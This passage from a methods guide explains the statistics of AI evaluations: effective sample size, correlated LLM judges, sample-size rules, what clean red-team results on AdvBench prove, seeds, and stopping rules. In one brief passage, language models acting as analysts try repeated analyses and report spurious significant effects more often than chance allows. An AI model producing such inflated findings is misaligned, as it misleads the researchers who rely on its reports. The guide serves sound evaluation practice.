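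For n instances with m runs on each (m replaces the K of the earlier formula), the variance of the average is (B + W/m)/n. Write σ² for B + W, the variance of a single run on a randomly drawn instance. Then B is ρσ² and W is (1 − ρ)σ², and substituting these gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{m}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{nm}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]$$

If all nm results were independent, the variance would be σ²/(nm). The factor in square brackets, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the *design effect*, the amount by which correlation inflates the variance. Dividing the number of results by it gives the *effective number of instances*:

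$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent 20 times on each of 5 tasks, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 100 runs are equivalent to 100/10.5, or about 9.5, independent observations. This exceeds the number of tasks because an independent observation here means a single run on a new task, which is a noisy measurement. Twenty runs on the same task measure performance on that task more precisely, and are equivalent to about 1.9 single runs on different tasks.

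As m grows, the effective number approaches n/ρ, which is 10 in this example. Raising the number of runs per task from 20 to 100 increases the effective number only from 9.5 to 9.9. Spreading the original 100 runs over 100 tasks, with one run per task, would increase it to 100, although the best division of runs also depends on what a new task costs.

The formula also applies one level up, where m is the number of instances in a linked family. GSM-Symbolic has 50 variants of each template. If ρ were 0.5 among variants of the same template, its 5,000 problems would be equivalent to about 196 independent ones for estimating a model's average accuracy on such problems.

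All this assumes equal numbers of runs and a known ρ. An evaluator has to estimate ρ from the results, and an estimate from five tasks will be rough. Lin recommends that researchers report the number of clusters and the intraclass correlation, which lets readers do the calculation themselves.

### How instances come to be linked

Repeated runs are easy to recognise as repeats. Other links are less obvious, because the instances have different names or different wording:

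- Shared templates. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of how harmful text in a prompt affects a model's later answers, used 35 questions, but many were versions of one another. The analysis groups them into 16 families.
- Paraphrases. A model that misreads one wording of a question may well misread the next.
- A common base model. Nadaf examined three models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. All three began as Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so any peculiarity of that model could affect them all.
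- Overlapping training data. Models from different developers learn from much of the same public text, and a leaked test question can end up in several training sets.
- The same harness. If its time limit is too short, the agent fails every task that has a slow solution.
- The same judge. A judge that prefers long answers will overrate them on every instance.

Separate experiments can also share causes. Nadaf found that two of the study's test sets contained the same 195 rows and that a third was a subset of them. Nadaf therefore called the agreement between the experiments a confirmation on shared questions rather than a replication.

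The harness and the judge need particular care because they usually affect every instance in an evaluation. If a judge scores all answers ten points too high, the average is ten points too high, but the differences between instances stay the same. The evaluator can't detect this error from the intraclass correlation or any other statistic calculated from that judge's scores alone. Detecting errors shared by every instance requires a second judge or a second harness.

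### Nine judges with about two effective votes

Many evaluators use language models as judges, and some use a panel of models so that the majority can outvote one model's mistakes. This works only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much the mistakes of nine models from seven developers overlapped. The models included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

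Each judge read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled every pair, and Kohli treated their majority label as correct. The calculation then had four steps:

1. For each judge, make a list of 1,000 entries, with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer.
2. For each of the 36 possible pairs of judges, calculate the correlation between their two lists (the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation applied to zeros and ones).
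3. Average the 36 correlations. The average was 0.391.
4. Divide the number of judges by the design effect, with this average in place of ρ:

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

The nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. The 95 percent interval, from 2.07 to 2.31, reflects uncertainty from the choice of sentence pairs but not from the choice of judges. The formula assumes that all pairs of judges are about equally correlated, so Kohli also used a method without that assumption, based on the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix, and got 2.16. If further judges were equally correlated with the rest, even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones (1/0.391).

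The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0 percent of the pairs, barely more than the best single judge's 71.8 percent. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. Kohli calculates that independent judges of the same accuracy would be wrong in only about 0.02 percent of such cases.

Choosing judges from different developers did little to make them more independent. The average correlation was 0.389 between models from different developers and about 0.436 between models from the same one. The most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, came from different developers and had a correlation of 0.603. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the effective number of judges fell to 1.93. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number to 1.94. On two similar datasets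 and a task of choosing the better of two answers, the effective number was between 1.99 and 2.48.

Some of this correlation could arise because any judge is likely to fail on hard items. To test this, Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items on which people had disagreed to a similar degree. After shuffling, the average correlation dropped to 0.060, so difficulty for humans explains only a small part of the original correlation. However, an item can still be hard for language models in a way that human disagreement doesn't capture.

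The majority label is also debatable where people disagree, and judges who depart from it together may be right. But on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the effective number rose only to 2.67. The evidence for strong dependence is good, at least for tasks with a fixed set of answers, though the exact figure may differ for newer models or for judging long pieces of writing.

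### Three checks for shared causes

The first check is a shared-cause table, with a row for each instance and a column for everything that could affect several instances at once. In this invented example, an evaluator has fine-tuned six models on bad advice and measured how often each gives harmful answers to unrelated questions:

| Model | Base model | Subject of advice | Question set | Judge | Harmful answers |
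|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | Medicine | A | J | 30% |
| 2 | P | Finance | A | J | 28% |
| 3 | P | Sport | A | J | 32% |
| 4 | Q | Medicine | A | J | 6% |
| 5 | Q | Medicine, new seed | A | J | 8% |
| 6 | R | Medicine | A | J | 4% |

The six fall into three families by base model. They all share one question set and one judge, so the evaluator can't tell from these results how much either matters. The evaluator can ask a person or another model to score a sample of the answers, or limit the claim to harmfulness as judge J scores it.

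It is best to group instances into families before looking at the results. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* did this using only the text of the questions, and its complete grouping is public, along with the reasons for it.

The second check is to correlate errors, as Kohli did. The evaluator gives all six models the same questions and calculates how strongly each pair's harmful answers coincide. If models 1, 2 and 3 fail on the same questions and the others fail elsewhere, the base model is probably a shared cause. Kohli's estimate took about 200 questions to stabilise. When the instances are tasks, the evaluator can instead check which tasks pass and fail together across many agents. In both cases, hard items make everything look correlated, so the evaluator should compare the correlations with those obtained by shuffling results among items of similar difficulty.

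The third check is to leave out one family at a time. The average of the six models is 18 percent. It rises to 23.5 percent without family Q and to 20.8 percent without R, but falls to 6 percent without P. The average therefore depends largely on one base model, and reporting it as "18 percent across six models" would mislead readers.

Leaving out families shows whether a result depends on one family, but it can miss dependence shared by all of them. When Kohli removed judges one at a time, the effective number never changed by more than 0.13, so no single judge was responsible for the correlation. The panel was still far from independent. The correlation of errors still has to be measured even when a result is stable under this check.

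### If full independence is out of reach

One could fairly object that no two instances in AI are completely independent, because developers train on overlapping text and copy one another's methods, and the people who write test tasks borrow from earlier tests. But nobody could make a scale claim if it required perfect independence.

But a shared cause is a problem only if the claim extends to cases without that cause. Six fine-tuned versions of one base model are weak evidence about language models in general, although their common origin does not weaken a claim about that base model.

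An evaluator can also estimate the benefit of partial independence. By Kohli's formula, reducing the average correlation between the nine judges from 0.39 to 0.20 would raise their effective number from 2.2 to 3.5, which is still far below nine but may be worth the effort. Ecologists had a similar argument about experiments that are too large to repeat. Some twenty years after the original paper, Hurlbert pointed out in a reply to the ecologist Lauri Oksanen that some kinds of experiment without replicated treatments still permit valid tests.

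To estimate the effect of a shared cause, an evaluator needs at least two values of it, such as two base models or two judges. An evaluator with only one can still narrow the claim. Lin advises researchers to keep their claims within what they have tested, and Nadaf does so, stating that the study establishes nothing beyond one model, family, size and fine-tuning method.

Evaluators can always narrow a claim, but it may then no longer answer the question that prompted the evaluation. A company choosing an agent for its private code learns little from a claim limited to twelve public Python projects, even if the statistics are sound. It may learn more from a few dozen tasks taken from its own repositories.

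## How many instances are enough

A company that tests an agent on a few dozen of its own tasks may have plenty of instances to support one claim but far too few to support another. The number it needs depends on the success rate it wants to claim, how confident it wants to be, how many failures it will tolerate, and how much results vary between instances. The simplest case is an agent that succeeds every time.

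### A perfect score

If an agent succeeds on a share R of all instances in the population, the chance that it succeeds on all n instances drawn independently at random is Rⁿ. An agent with a 90 percent success rate succeeds on ten out of ten about 35 percent of the time, so that result is weak evidence of a rate above 90 percent. The same agent succeeds on 29 out of 29 less than 5 percent of the time.

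To claim with confidence C that the rate exceeds R, the evaluator needs enough instances that an agent with a rate of exactly R would get a perfect score at most 1 − C of the time:

$$R^n \le 1 - C$$

Taking logarithms gives n ln(R) ≤ ln(1 − C). Because ln(R) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(R)}$$

This is the all-successes rule. An evaluator who follows it at 95 percent confidence has at most a 5 percent chance of wrongly passing an agent whose success rate is R or lower. The last column of the table gives the number of instances needed if the plan allows one failure.

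| Success rate to exceed | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 95% confidence, one failure allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 80% | 11 | 14 | 21 | 22 |
| 90% | 22 | 29 | 44 | 46 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 | 90 | 93 |
| 99% | 230 | 299 | 459 | 473 |

Engineers call this the success run theorem, and Jose (2023) describes it as one of the most common justifications for sample sizes in pass-or-fail testing. *Attribute Reliability and the Success Run* (1997) also develops a Bayesian version with a uniform prior, which needs one fewer instance (for example, 28 instead of 29) because the prior counts as one extra success.

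An evaluator can also base the rule on the results. If an agent succeeds on all n instances, the 95 percent lower bound on its success rate is 0.05 to the power 1/n. That bound is 37 percent for three instances, 55 percent for five and 74 percent for ten. An evaluator who sees three successes and no failures therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95 percent level, that the agent fails on most instances.

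A good agent can easily fail such a test. One with a true success rate of 95 percent gets 29 out of 29 only 23 percent of the time, so an evaluator who demands a perfect score will usually reject it, even though its rate is above 90 percent. Allowing one failure gives good agents a better chance of passing but requires more instances. An agent with a 98 percent success rate has a 56 percent chance of passing the 29-instance test and a 77 percent chance of passing a 46-instance test that allows one failure. Both tests are equally strict for an agent with a 90 percent success rate.

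If a plan allows no failures and one occurs, the result no longer supports the planned claim. The documentation for `reliability`, a Python package for engineers, gives 2,995 instances for a 99.9 percent success rate and says that after any failure, users must recalculate the bounds from the actual results.

For pass-or-fail results on randomly drawn instances, the table already accounts for variation between instances. For numerical scores, such as the share of a program's tests that pass, the evaluator has to estimate the variation. If scores have a standard deviation of s, estimating their average to within a margin d at 95 percent confidence takes roughly (1.96 s/d)² instances. A margin of 5 percentage points requires 16 instances if the standard deviation is 10 points, but 139 if it is 30. The formula slightly underestimates the number needed when samples are small, because it treats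 s as known.

### No failures seen

Safety evaluators often have the mirror image of this problem. They look for something bad, such as a harmful answer, and never find it. If the bad event has probability p on each instance, the chance of seeing none in n instances is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and using the approximation ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, which is accurate for small p, gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln(0.05)}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

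This upper bound is known as the *rule of three*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought it to doctors' attention in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues repeated the warning for surgeons who reported operations without complications, and recommended the rule for samples above 30.

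Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, return to an example from the 1983 paper. Radiologists inject patients with a contrast agent to make scans clearer, and the old agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15 percent of patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk at no more than 1.8 percent. That upper limit is twelve times the old agent's risk, so the result does not show that the new agent is safer.

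Good prior information changes the answer a great deal. Winkler and colleagues start from a belief that the new agent is probably about as risky as the old one, with only a 5 percent chance of being more than five times as risky. After 167 patients without a reaction, their 95 percent upper limit on the risk is 0.11 percent instead of 1.8 percent. Most of the difference comes from the prior, so a reader who doubts the prior should also doubt the lower figure.

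An upper bound is also a poor substitute for a best estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three's upper bound for the false-positive rate looked cautious, but it gave her a lower chance of having the disorder, 1.8 percent, than the 5.3 percent calculated from the team's best estimate of that rate.

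The rule also assumes that the evaluator would have noticed the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "zero events" report to ask how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients took part and for how long. For an AI evaluation, the corresponding questions are whether the judge recognises harmful answers and whether the runs were long enough for the behaviour to appear.

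### How much a clean safety result proves

In a red-team evaluation, testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how far a result with no harmful answers should shift belief between two harm rates. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose that a developer says new training has cut a model's harm rate from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent, and that all 520 prompts produce harmless answers.

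If the rate were still 0.1 percent, the chance of this clean result would be 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59 percent. If it had fallen to 0.05 percent, the chance would be 0.9995⁵²⁰, or 77 percent. The likelihood ratio is the first chance divided by the second:

$$\left(\frac{1-0.001}{1-0.0005}\right)^{520} = 0.77$$

A ratio of 1 would mean the result was no evidence for either rate. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely should lower the probability of the higher one from 50 to 44 percent. Both rates usually produce a clean result, so seeing one is only weak evidence for the lower rate.

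If one of the 520 answers is harmful, the ratio gains a factor of 2, because a failure is twice as probable at the higher rate. The other 519 answers are still clean, so the ratio is 2 × (0.999/0.9995)⁵¹⁹, or 1.54. The probability of the higher rate rises from 50 to 61 percent, because at these rates one failure raises it more than 519 clean answers lower it.

The comparison gives different results at other harm rates. In the table, a ratio below 1 favours the lower rate, and a ratio above 1 favours the higher one.

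| Harm rates compared | 520 clean answers | 1 harmful answer in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% and 0.005% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

Suppose an evaluation uses 520 prompts to test a claim that the rate of harm has been halved. A result with no failures supports the lower rate, while a single failure can support the higher one. The two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 0.13 percent. Below that, the single failure is stronger evidence, though it never shifts the odds by more than a factor of two. Above it, the result with no failures is stronger. Once the higher rate passes about 0.27 percent, even a single failure favours the lower rate, because the higher rate would be expected to produce more than one. These comparisons apply to how often harm occurs, not to whether it can occur.

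Kaur judges safety benchmarks more favourably than many critics do. A test of 299 independent prompts with no harmful responses supports a harm rate below 1 percent at 95 percent confidence (the same number of prompts as in the all-successes table). The same result on AdvBench bounds the rate at 0.57 percent. A bound of 0.1 percent requires 2,995 prompts, but the largest of the eight sets Kaur reviewed has 2,100. When comparing two models, detecting a fall from 1 percent to 0.5 percent with 80 percent probability requires about 3,700 prompts for each model.

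Kaur also offers a way to choose how much evidence to require. A regulator might consider releasing an unsafe model 100 times worse than delaying a safe one. If the regulator initially thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, release is justified only when the clean result's ratio is 0.01 or lower. When the acceptable harm rate is half the suspected rate, reaching that ratio takes 915 clean prompts for a suspected rate of 1 percent and about 92,000 for a suspected rate of 0.01 percent.

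These counts assume independent prompts, and sets built from shared templates have fewer effective instances. Evaluators also need to count failures in the same unit as trials. In Kaur's example, Anthropic reported in its Claude 2 model card that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal, which gives a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for prompts. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses among the 1,640, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users would experience.

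One campaign by a skilled team can provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose the team would break an unsafe model in 90 percent of its campaigns but an acceptable one in only 10 percent. If one campaign fails, the likelihood ratio for unsafe versus acceptable is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. To match that, an evaluator comparing harm rates of 0.1 and 0.05 percent would need around 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses. Kaur chose these percentages for illustration. Measuring a team's real success rates is difficult because the team would have to try its methods on a model known to be unsafe and on an acceptable one. The campaign is a single trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because the testers adapt each prompt to the answers before it.

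### When the claim is about direction

Many claims are only about direction, such as that a new training method makes models more honest. For these an evaluator can use the *sign test*, which ignores the size of each difference. If the method made no difference, each independent comparison would be equally likely to favour the new method or the old one (leaving out ties). The chance that n comparisons all favour the new method is then 1/2ⁿ. The chance that they all agree in either direction is twice that, and this is the two-sided p-value:

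| Comparisons, all agreeing | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sided p | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.008 |

Six is therefore the smallest number of instances that can reach the usual threshold of 0.05. An evaluator who named the expected direction before seeing the results may use the one-sided p-value, which is 0.031 for five instances. The one-sided test is equivalent to the all-successes rule with R at 50 percent, where five instances were also enough.

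The six-instance minimum is easy to get wrong. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review with eight cases, first stated that five wins and no losses would be significant, then corrected the figure to six wins. It also notes that repeating the same cases cannot help reach that minimum.

With only the minimum number of instances, the test can easily miss a real improvement. If the new method is better on 80 percent of instances, all six comparisons will favour it only 26 percent of the time. Eight comparisons must also all agree, because a split of seven to one gives a p-value of 0.07. With more instances, the required majority shrinks. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), which tests memory in software agents, has 60 test situations, so a split of 39 to 21 is enough.

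### Three seeds or three repeats

Researchers often train three models from different seeds, or repeat an evaluation three times, and treat agreement as confirmation. By the sign test, three results would agree in direction 25 percent of the time even if there were no effect. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) calls a difference "stable" when all three replicates have the same sign, and applies this to 21 combinations of a model and a subject area. If there were no real differences and no ties, about five of the 21 would be labelled stable by chance. The paper also reports whether each confidence interval excludes zero, so it does not rely on this label alone.

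Three seeds can still be enough if the effect is large compared with the variation between seeds. A t-test accounts for this by comparing the average difference with the spread of the results, but the sign test ignores both. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) trained a new language-model design and three alternatives with three seeds each, and the new design had a lower prediction error than every alternative (p < 0.005).

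The t-test gains this sensitivity by assuming that the variation between seeds roughly follows a bell curve, which nobody can check with three results. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared two methods using three training runs each, and a t-test gave p-values between 0.003 and 0.008 on four measures. An exact test based only on ranks, which doesn't make that assumption, gave 0.10 on all four. That is the lowest value the rank test can give with so few runs, because 2 of the 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three separate them completely.

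Results from three seeds may also agree in direction but differ a good deal in size. In a pilot experiment in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), the differences between two training methods were 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. All are positive, but the 95 percent interval for the average runs from −0.023 to 0.069.

Small sets also miss real effects. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) found no significant difference between its training method and four alternatives on one noisy task with five seeds. A simulation based on those seeds showed that, if the alternatives' worst-case results were 1.5 times as large, the test would detect the difference only 33 percent of the time with five seeds, compared with 69 percent with ten and 84 percent with fifteen. The actual comparison with fifteen seeds found significant differences from all four alternatives.

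A non-significant result from two or three seeds is not evidence that two methods perform equally well. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, reanalysed a comparison of two methods for training image classifiers to recognise unfamiliar images. The original study had trained two models with each method and tried to show that their average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed by less than 0.01. Even if the methods were identical, the study would have had about a 3 percent chance of showing this with two models per method, compared with 80 percent with twelve.

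Krishnamachari recommends basing the number of seeds on a pilot rather than on custom. The pilot uses about ten seeds to estimate the standard deviation, s, of the difference between two methods. The evaluator also chooses the smallest difference worth detecting, Δ. An 80 percent chance of detecting it at the 0.05 level takes about 8 × (s/Δ)² seeds, which is 8 if s equals Δ and 32 if s is twice Δ. A pilot can underestimate s by chance and lead to a study that is too small. Knopov and Shvai substantially reduced this problem in their experiments by using an upper confidence bound on the pilot's variance.

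On these figures, three instances are reasonable for a pilot or a very large effect, but a poor default for a claim about scale. Three repeats with one trained model are weaker evidence than three independent instances.

### Choosing the instances

All the bounds on success rates assume random draws. In practice the evaluator lists the population, or as much of it as possible, and picks tasks from the list with a random number generator. Taking the first thirty tasks is not a substitute, because people often arrange tasks by date, difficulty or subject.

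In *stratified* sampling, the evaluator divides the population into groups and draws at random within each. This guarantees that small groups appear, but the evaluator must then weight each group by its share of the population when calculating the overall average. Suppose 80 percent of a company's tasks are routine repairs and the rest are large changes, and an agent completes 90 percent of the repairs and 20 percent of the large changes. Its overall success rate is 76 percent. An evaluator who tests equal numbers of each kind and takes a simple average will get about 55 percent.

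Results can differ widely from one group to another. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) gave a model 75 prompts in English and recorded no unsafe responses. The exact version of the rule of three puts the rate for such prompts at no more than 3.9 percent. The same prompts produced between five and eight unsafe responses in each of five other languages, or 7 to 11 percent. The exact rates are uncertain because there were few unsafe responses and a program both translated the prompts and scored the answers, but the English bound clearly did not rule out higher rates in other languages. To claim at least 90 percent success separately for each of six languages, an evaluator would need 29 clean instances in every language, or 174 in total.

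An evaluator who can run only a handful of instances may do better to choose ones that differ as much as possible. Five bugs from five very different projects are a good test of breadth, because any failure points to a kind of project where the claim may not hold. But the results can't be used to estimate a success rate, because the evaluator did not draw the projects at random and a rare kind of project counts as much as a common one. Five successes out of five would show that the agent can handle varied projects, but the 55 percent lower bound would not apply.

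Dissimilar instances matter most when a claim extends beyond one benchmark. Showing how far a result depends on the choice of benchmark requires results on several benchmarks or an explicit model of how benchmarks come about. Knopov and Shvai note that more training runs or more questions from the same source cannot show this.

### Deciding when to stop

The all-successes rule also assumes that the evaluator fixed the number of instances beforehand. An agent that succeeds on half of all instances has a 3 percent chance of succeeding on all five instances if the number is fixed in advance. If the evaluator instead tests up to 20 and stops after the first five successes in a row, the chance of seeing such a streak is 25 percent.

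Evaluators can make a milder form of this mistake with good intentions. Suppose an evaluator plans 29 instances to support a 90 percent success rate and sees a failure. The table allows one failure in 46 instances, so the evaluator continues to 46, and after a second failure to 61, where it allows two. Each step looks correct by itself, but together they give an agent with a success rate of exactly 90 percent a 9 percent chance of passing instead of 5.

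There are several sound ways to stop:

- Fix the number of instances and permitted failures in writing. Testing can still end early once there are too many failures, since the agent can no longer pass.
- Include a second chance in the plan. For a 90 percent rate, the agent could pass after 32 successes in a row or, if exactly one of the first 32 fails, after 52 instances with no further failure. An agent at 90 percent passes 4.9 percent of the time.
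- Use a test that remains valid whenever testing stops.

Abraham Wald developed sequential tests of this third kind in the 1940s. To test for a success rate above 90 percent, an evaluator can start with a score of 1, multiply it by 0.98/0.90 after each success and by 0.02/0.10 after each failure, and accept the claim if the score reaches 20. The 0.98 is the success rate the evaluator hopes to find, and it must not change during the test. If an agent's true success rate is 90 percent, the average multiplier is 1, so the score has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. A perfect agent needs 36 instances instead of 29, and each failure requires about 19 more successes to offset.

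*CITE* (2026) describes a test for repeated answers from a language model that lets the evaluator stop at any time, and it has a similar drawback. It reached a conclusion up to 8.7 percentage points less often than a test with a fixed sample size, though the fixed-size test is not valid if the evaluator uses the results so far to decide when to stop.

An evaluator can also stop when the estimate is precise enough, whether the result is good or bad. Pilditch built a tool for the UK AI Security Institute that stops once an interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as 5 percentage points. In nine trials, each with 2,000 planned runs or slightly fewer, it would have avoided 57 to 97 percent of the runs, and no score changed by more than 2.2 points. The instances within each group must be statistically interchangeable, and the evaluator should present them in random order, because a series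 of easy tasks at the start could end the test too soon. Intervals also become narrow when an agent fails almost every time, which is when a rare success may matter most for safety. The tool therefore treats the interval as five times as wide if estimated performance is below 1 percent.

Evaluators also need to choose their method of analysis in advance. In *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (2026), language models analysed simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. When the models could try ten rounds of analyses on the complete data, they reported a significant effect in 9.6 to 12.5 percent of experiments, depending on the model, instead of the expected 5 percent. When they had to choose each analysis before seeing the next batch of data, they did so in 5.4 to 7.9 percent.

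### With only two or three instances

Sometimes more instances are not available. A laboratory may be able to afford only two large training runs, or only three suitable discoveries may exist. Two successes out of two give a lower bound of 22 percent on the success rate, and no analysis can make that strong evidence of a high rate without further assumptions.

The evaluator can still make a claim that fits the evidence, such as that the agent succeeded on these three instances. A failure can be more informative. If an agent succeeds at least 99 percent of the time, as its developer claims, the chance of any failure in three random instances is at most 3 percent, so a single failure is good evidence against the claim.

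Writing down a precise prediction for each instance before testing it also helps. A useless theory has a 12.5 percent chance of getting three yes-or-no predictions right, but only a 0.1 percent chance if each prediction picks one of ten equally likely outcomes. Luck is therefore a much less plausible explanation for three correct predictions when they are precise, although such a result is little help in estimating how many untested instances would behave the same way.

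When the instances are training runs, the evaluator should publish each run's result, not just the average, and treat the set as a pilot for anyone able to do more runs. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026), which had one training run per condition, calls its comparisons descriptive and asks for at least five seeds before anyone draws a firm conclusion. A two-sided sign test would require at least six to reach significance at the 5% level, even if every seed gave a result in the same direction.

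## Dividing a budget between new instances and repeated runs

An evaluator who knows how many instances a claim needs still has to decide how many times to run each one. The same budget can pay for new instances or more runs on existing ones, and the best split depends on how much results vary and how much a new instance and a repeated run each cost.

Suppose an evaluator draws n instances at random and runs an agent m times on each. Each run's score is the sum of three parts: the population average, how much easier or harder the instance is than average, and how much better or worse the run went than usual for that instance. The second part has variance B (between instances) and the third has variance W (within instances).

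Averaging the m runs on one instance divides W by m but does nothing to B, because all m runs share the same instance. Averaging over n independent instances then divides both by n, which gives the earlier formula:

$$\frac{B}{n} + \frac{W}{nm}$$

Here nm is the total number of runs. If that total is fixed, the way the evaluator spreads the runs affects only the first term.

Take 60 runs, with B at 0.09 and W at 0.15. An agent has these values if it succeeds on 60 percent of runs and two runs on the same task disagree 30 percent of the time. (For pass-or-fail results, W is half the rate of disagreement, and B + W is 0.6 × 0.4.)

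| Design | B/n | W/(nm) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 tasks × 20 runs | 0.0300 | 0.0025 | 0.18 |
| 12 tasks × 5 runs | 0.0075 | 0.0025 | 0.10 |
| 60 tasks × 1 run | 0.0015 | 0.0025 | 0.063 |

With three tasks, the standard error is 0.18, which gives a 95 percent margin of about 35 percentage points either way. Repeating those tasks, however many times, would only reduce the standard error to 0.17. With 60 tasks, the margin is about 12 points.

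### When new instances are expensive

The table treats a new task as free, which it often isn't. Someone has to write the task, set up its software and check that a correct solution passes. Let C be the cost of adding an instance and c the cost of a run. A budget T then pays for n = T/(C + mc) instances, and substituting this into the formula gives a variance of

$$\frac{1}{T}\left(CB + cW + mcB + \frac{CW}{m}\right)$$

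The first two terms in the brackets don't depend on m. The third grows with m and the fourth shrinks, and their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. Setting mcB equal to CW/m gives the best number of runs per instance:

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{C}{c}\times\frac{W}{B}}$$

Suppose a company pays $300 for each new task and $20 for each run, with the same B and W as before. The formula gives the square root of 15 × 1.67, which is 5. A budget of $24,000 allows these designs:

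| Runs per task | Tasks affordable | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 | 5.7 points |
| 2 | 70 | 4.9 points |
| 5 | 60 | 4.5 points |
| 10 | 48 | 4.7 points |
| 20 | 34 | 5.4 points |

Repeated runs are worth paying for here. To match the precision of the five-run design with one run per task, the company would need 120 tasks, which would cost $38,400. Any number of runs per task from two to ten gives nearly the same precision.

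If the tasks already exist and cost nothing to add, C is zero and the evaluator should run as many tasks as possible, once each. When the instances are trained models, training one may cost a thousand times as much as evaluating it, so the evaluator should usually run the evaluation many times on each model, though repeated runs can't make up for having only one model.

### Measured values of B and W

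In the worked example, W was larger than B, but Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) found the opposite on a real benchmark in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They tested 16 models on 99 recent problems from the programming site LeetCode, with two prompts and five runs for each combination. For the median model, W was about a third of B, because around 80 percent of the problems had the same result on all five runs. Unlimited repeats would narrow that model's confidence interval by only 14 percent, and would narrow no model's interval by more than 23 percent.

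Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeated runs become worthwhile once a new problem costs about 3.5 times as much as a run, the ratio at which m*, the optimal number of runs per problem, reaches 1. But runs come in whole numbers, and by the same formula a second run on every problem is better than extra problems only above a ratio of about 7. Five runs are optimal at a ratio of about 88.

These figures come from one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3. Higher temperatures or more problems of middling difficulty would raise W and make repeats more useful. In Miller's illustration, where W is twice B, running each question twice instead of once reduces the variance by a third, six runs reduce it by five-ninths, and unlimited runs would reduce it by two-thirds.

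An evaluator can estimate the variances B and W from a pilot with two or three runs per instance, and Zhou and colleagues consider this the best reason to repeat runs on their benchmark. A single run per instance gives a valid error bar for a claim about new instances, but it can't separate the two variances. Pooling repeated runs as if they were independent would be pseudoreplication. On the LeetCode data, pooling gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for a claim about new problems, and about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about only the 99 problems tested.

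Lowering the temperature so that runs agree is not a good way to gain precision. Miller imagines true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0 the model always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. W falls from 1/6 to zero, but B rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The variance of a single run is still 1/4, but repeats can no longer reduce it. If the answer is a single token (a word or part of one) and the model doesn't reason first, Miller recommends scoring the question by the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which removes W without repeats.

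Each repeated run must also generate a new reply. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, asked language-model judges to score each answer three times and at first got identical replies in 99.8 percent of cases, because the service carrying the requests had stored the first reply and sent it again. If this had gone unnoticed, the judges would have seemed almost perfectly consistent.

### Reliability on one instance

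All of this concerns the average over a population. Showing that an agent can be trusted with one particular job, such as processing a company's refunds, requires repeated runs of that job. The all-successes rule then applies to runs instead of instances, so 29 successes in 29 independent runs support a success rate above 90 percent on that job, but not on other jobs.

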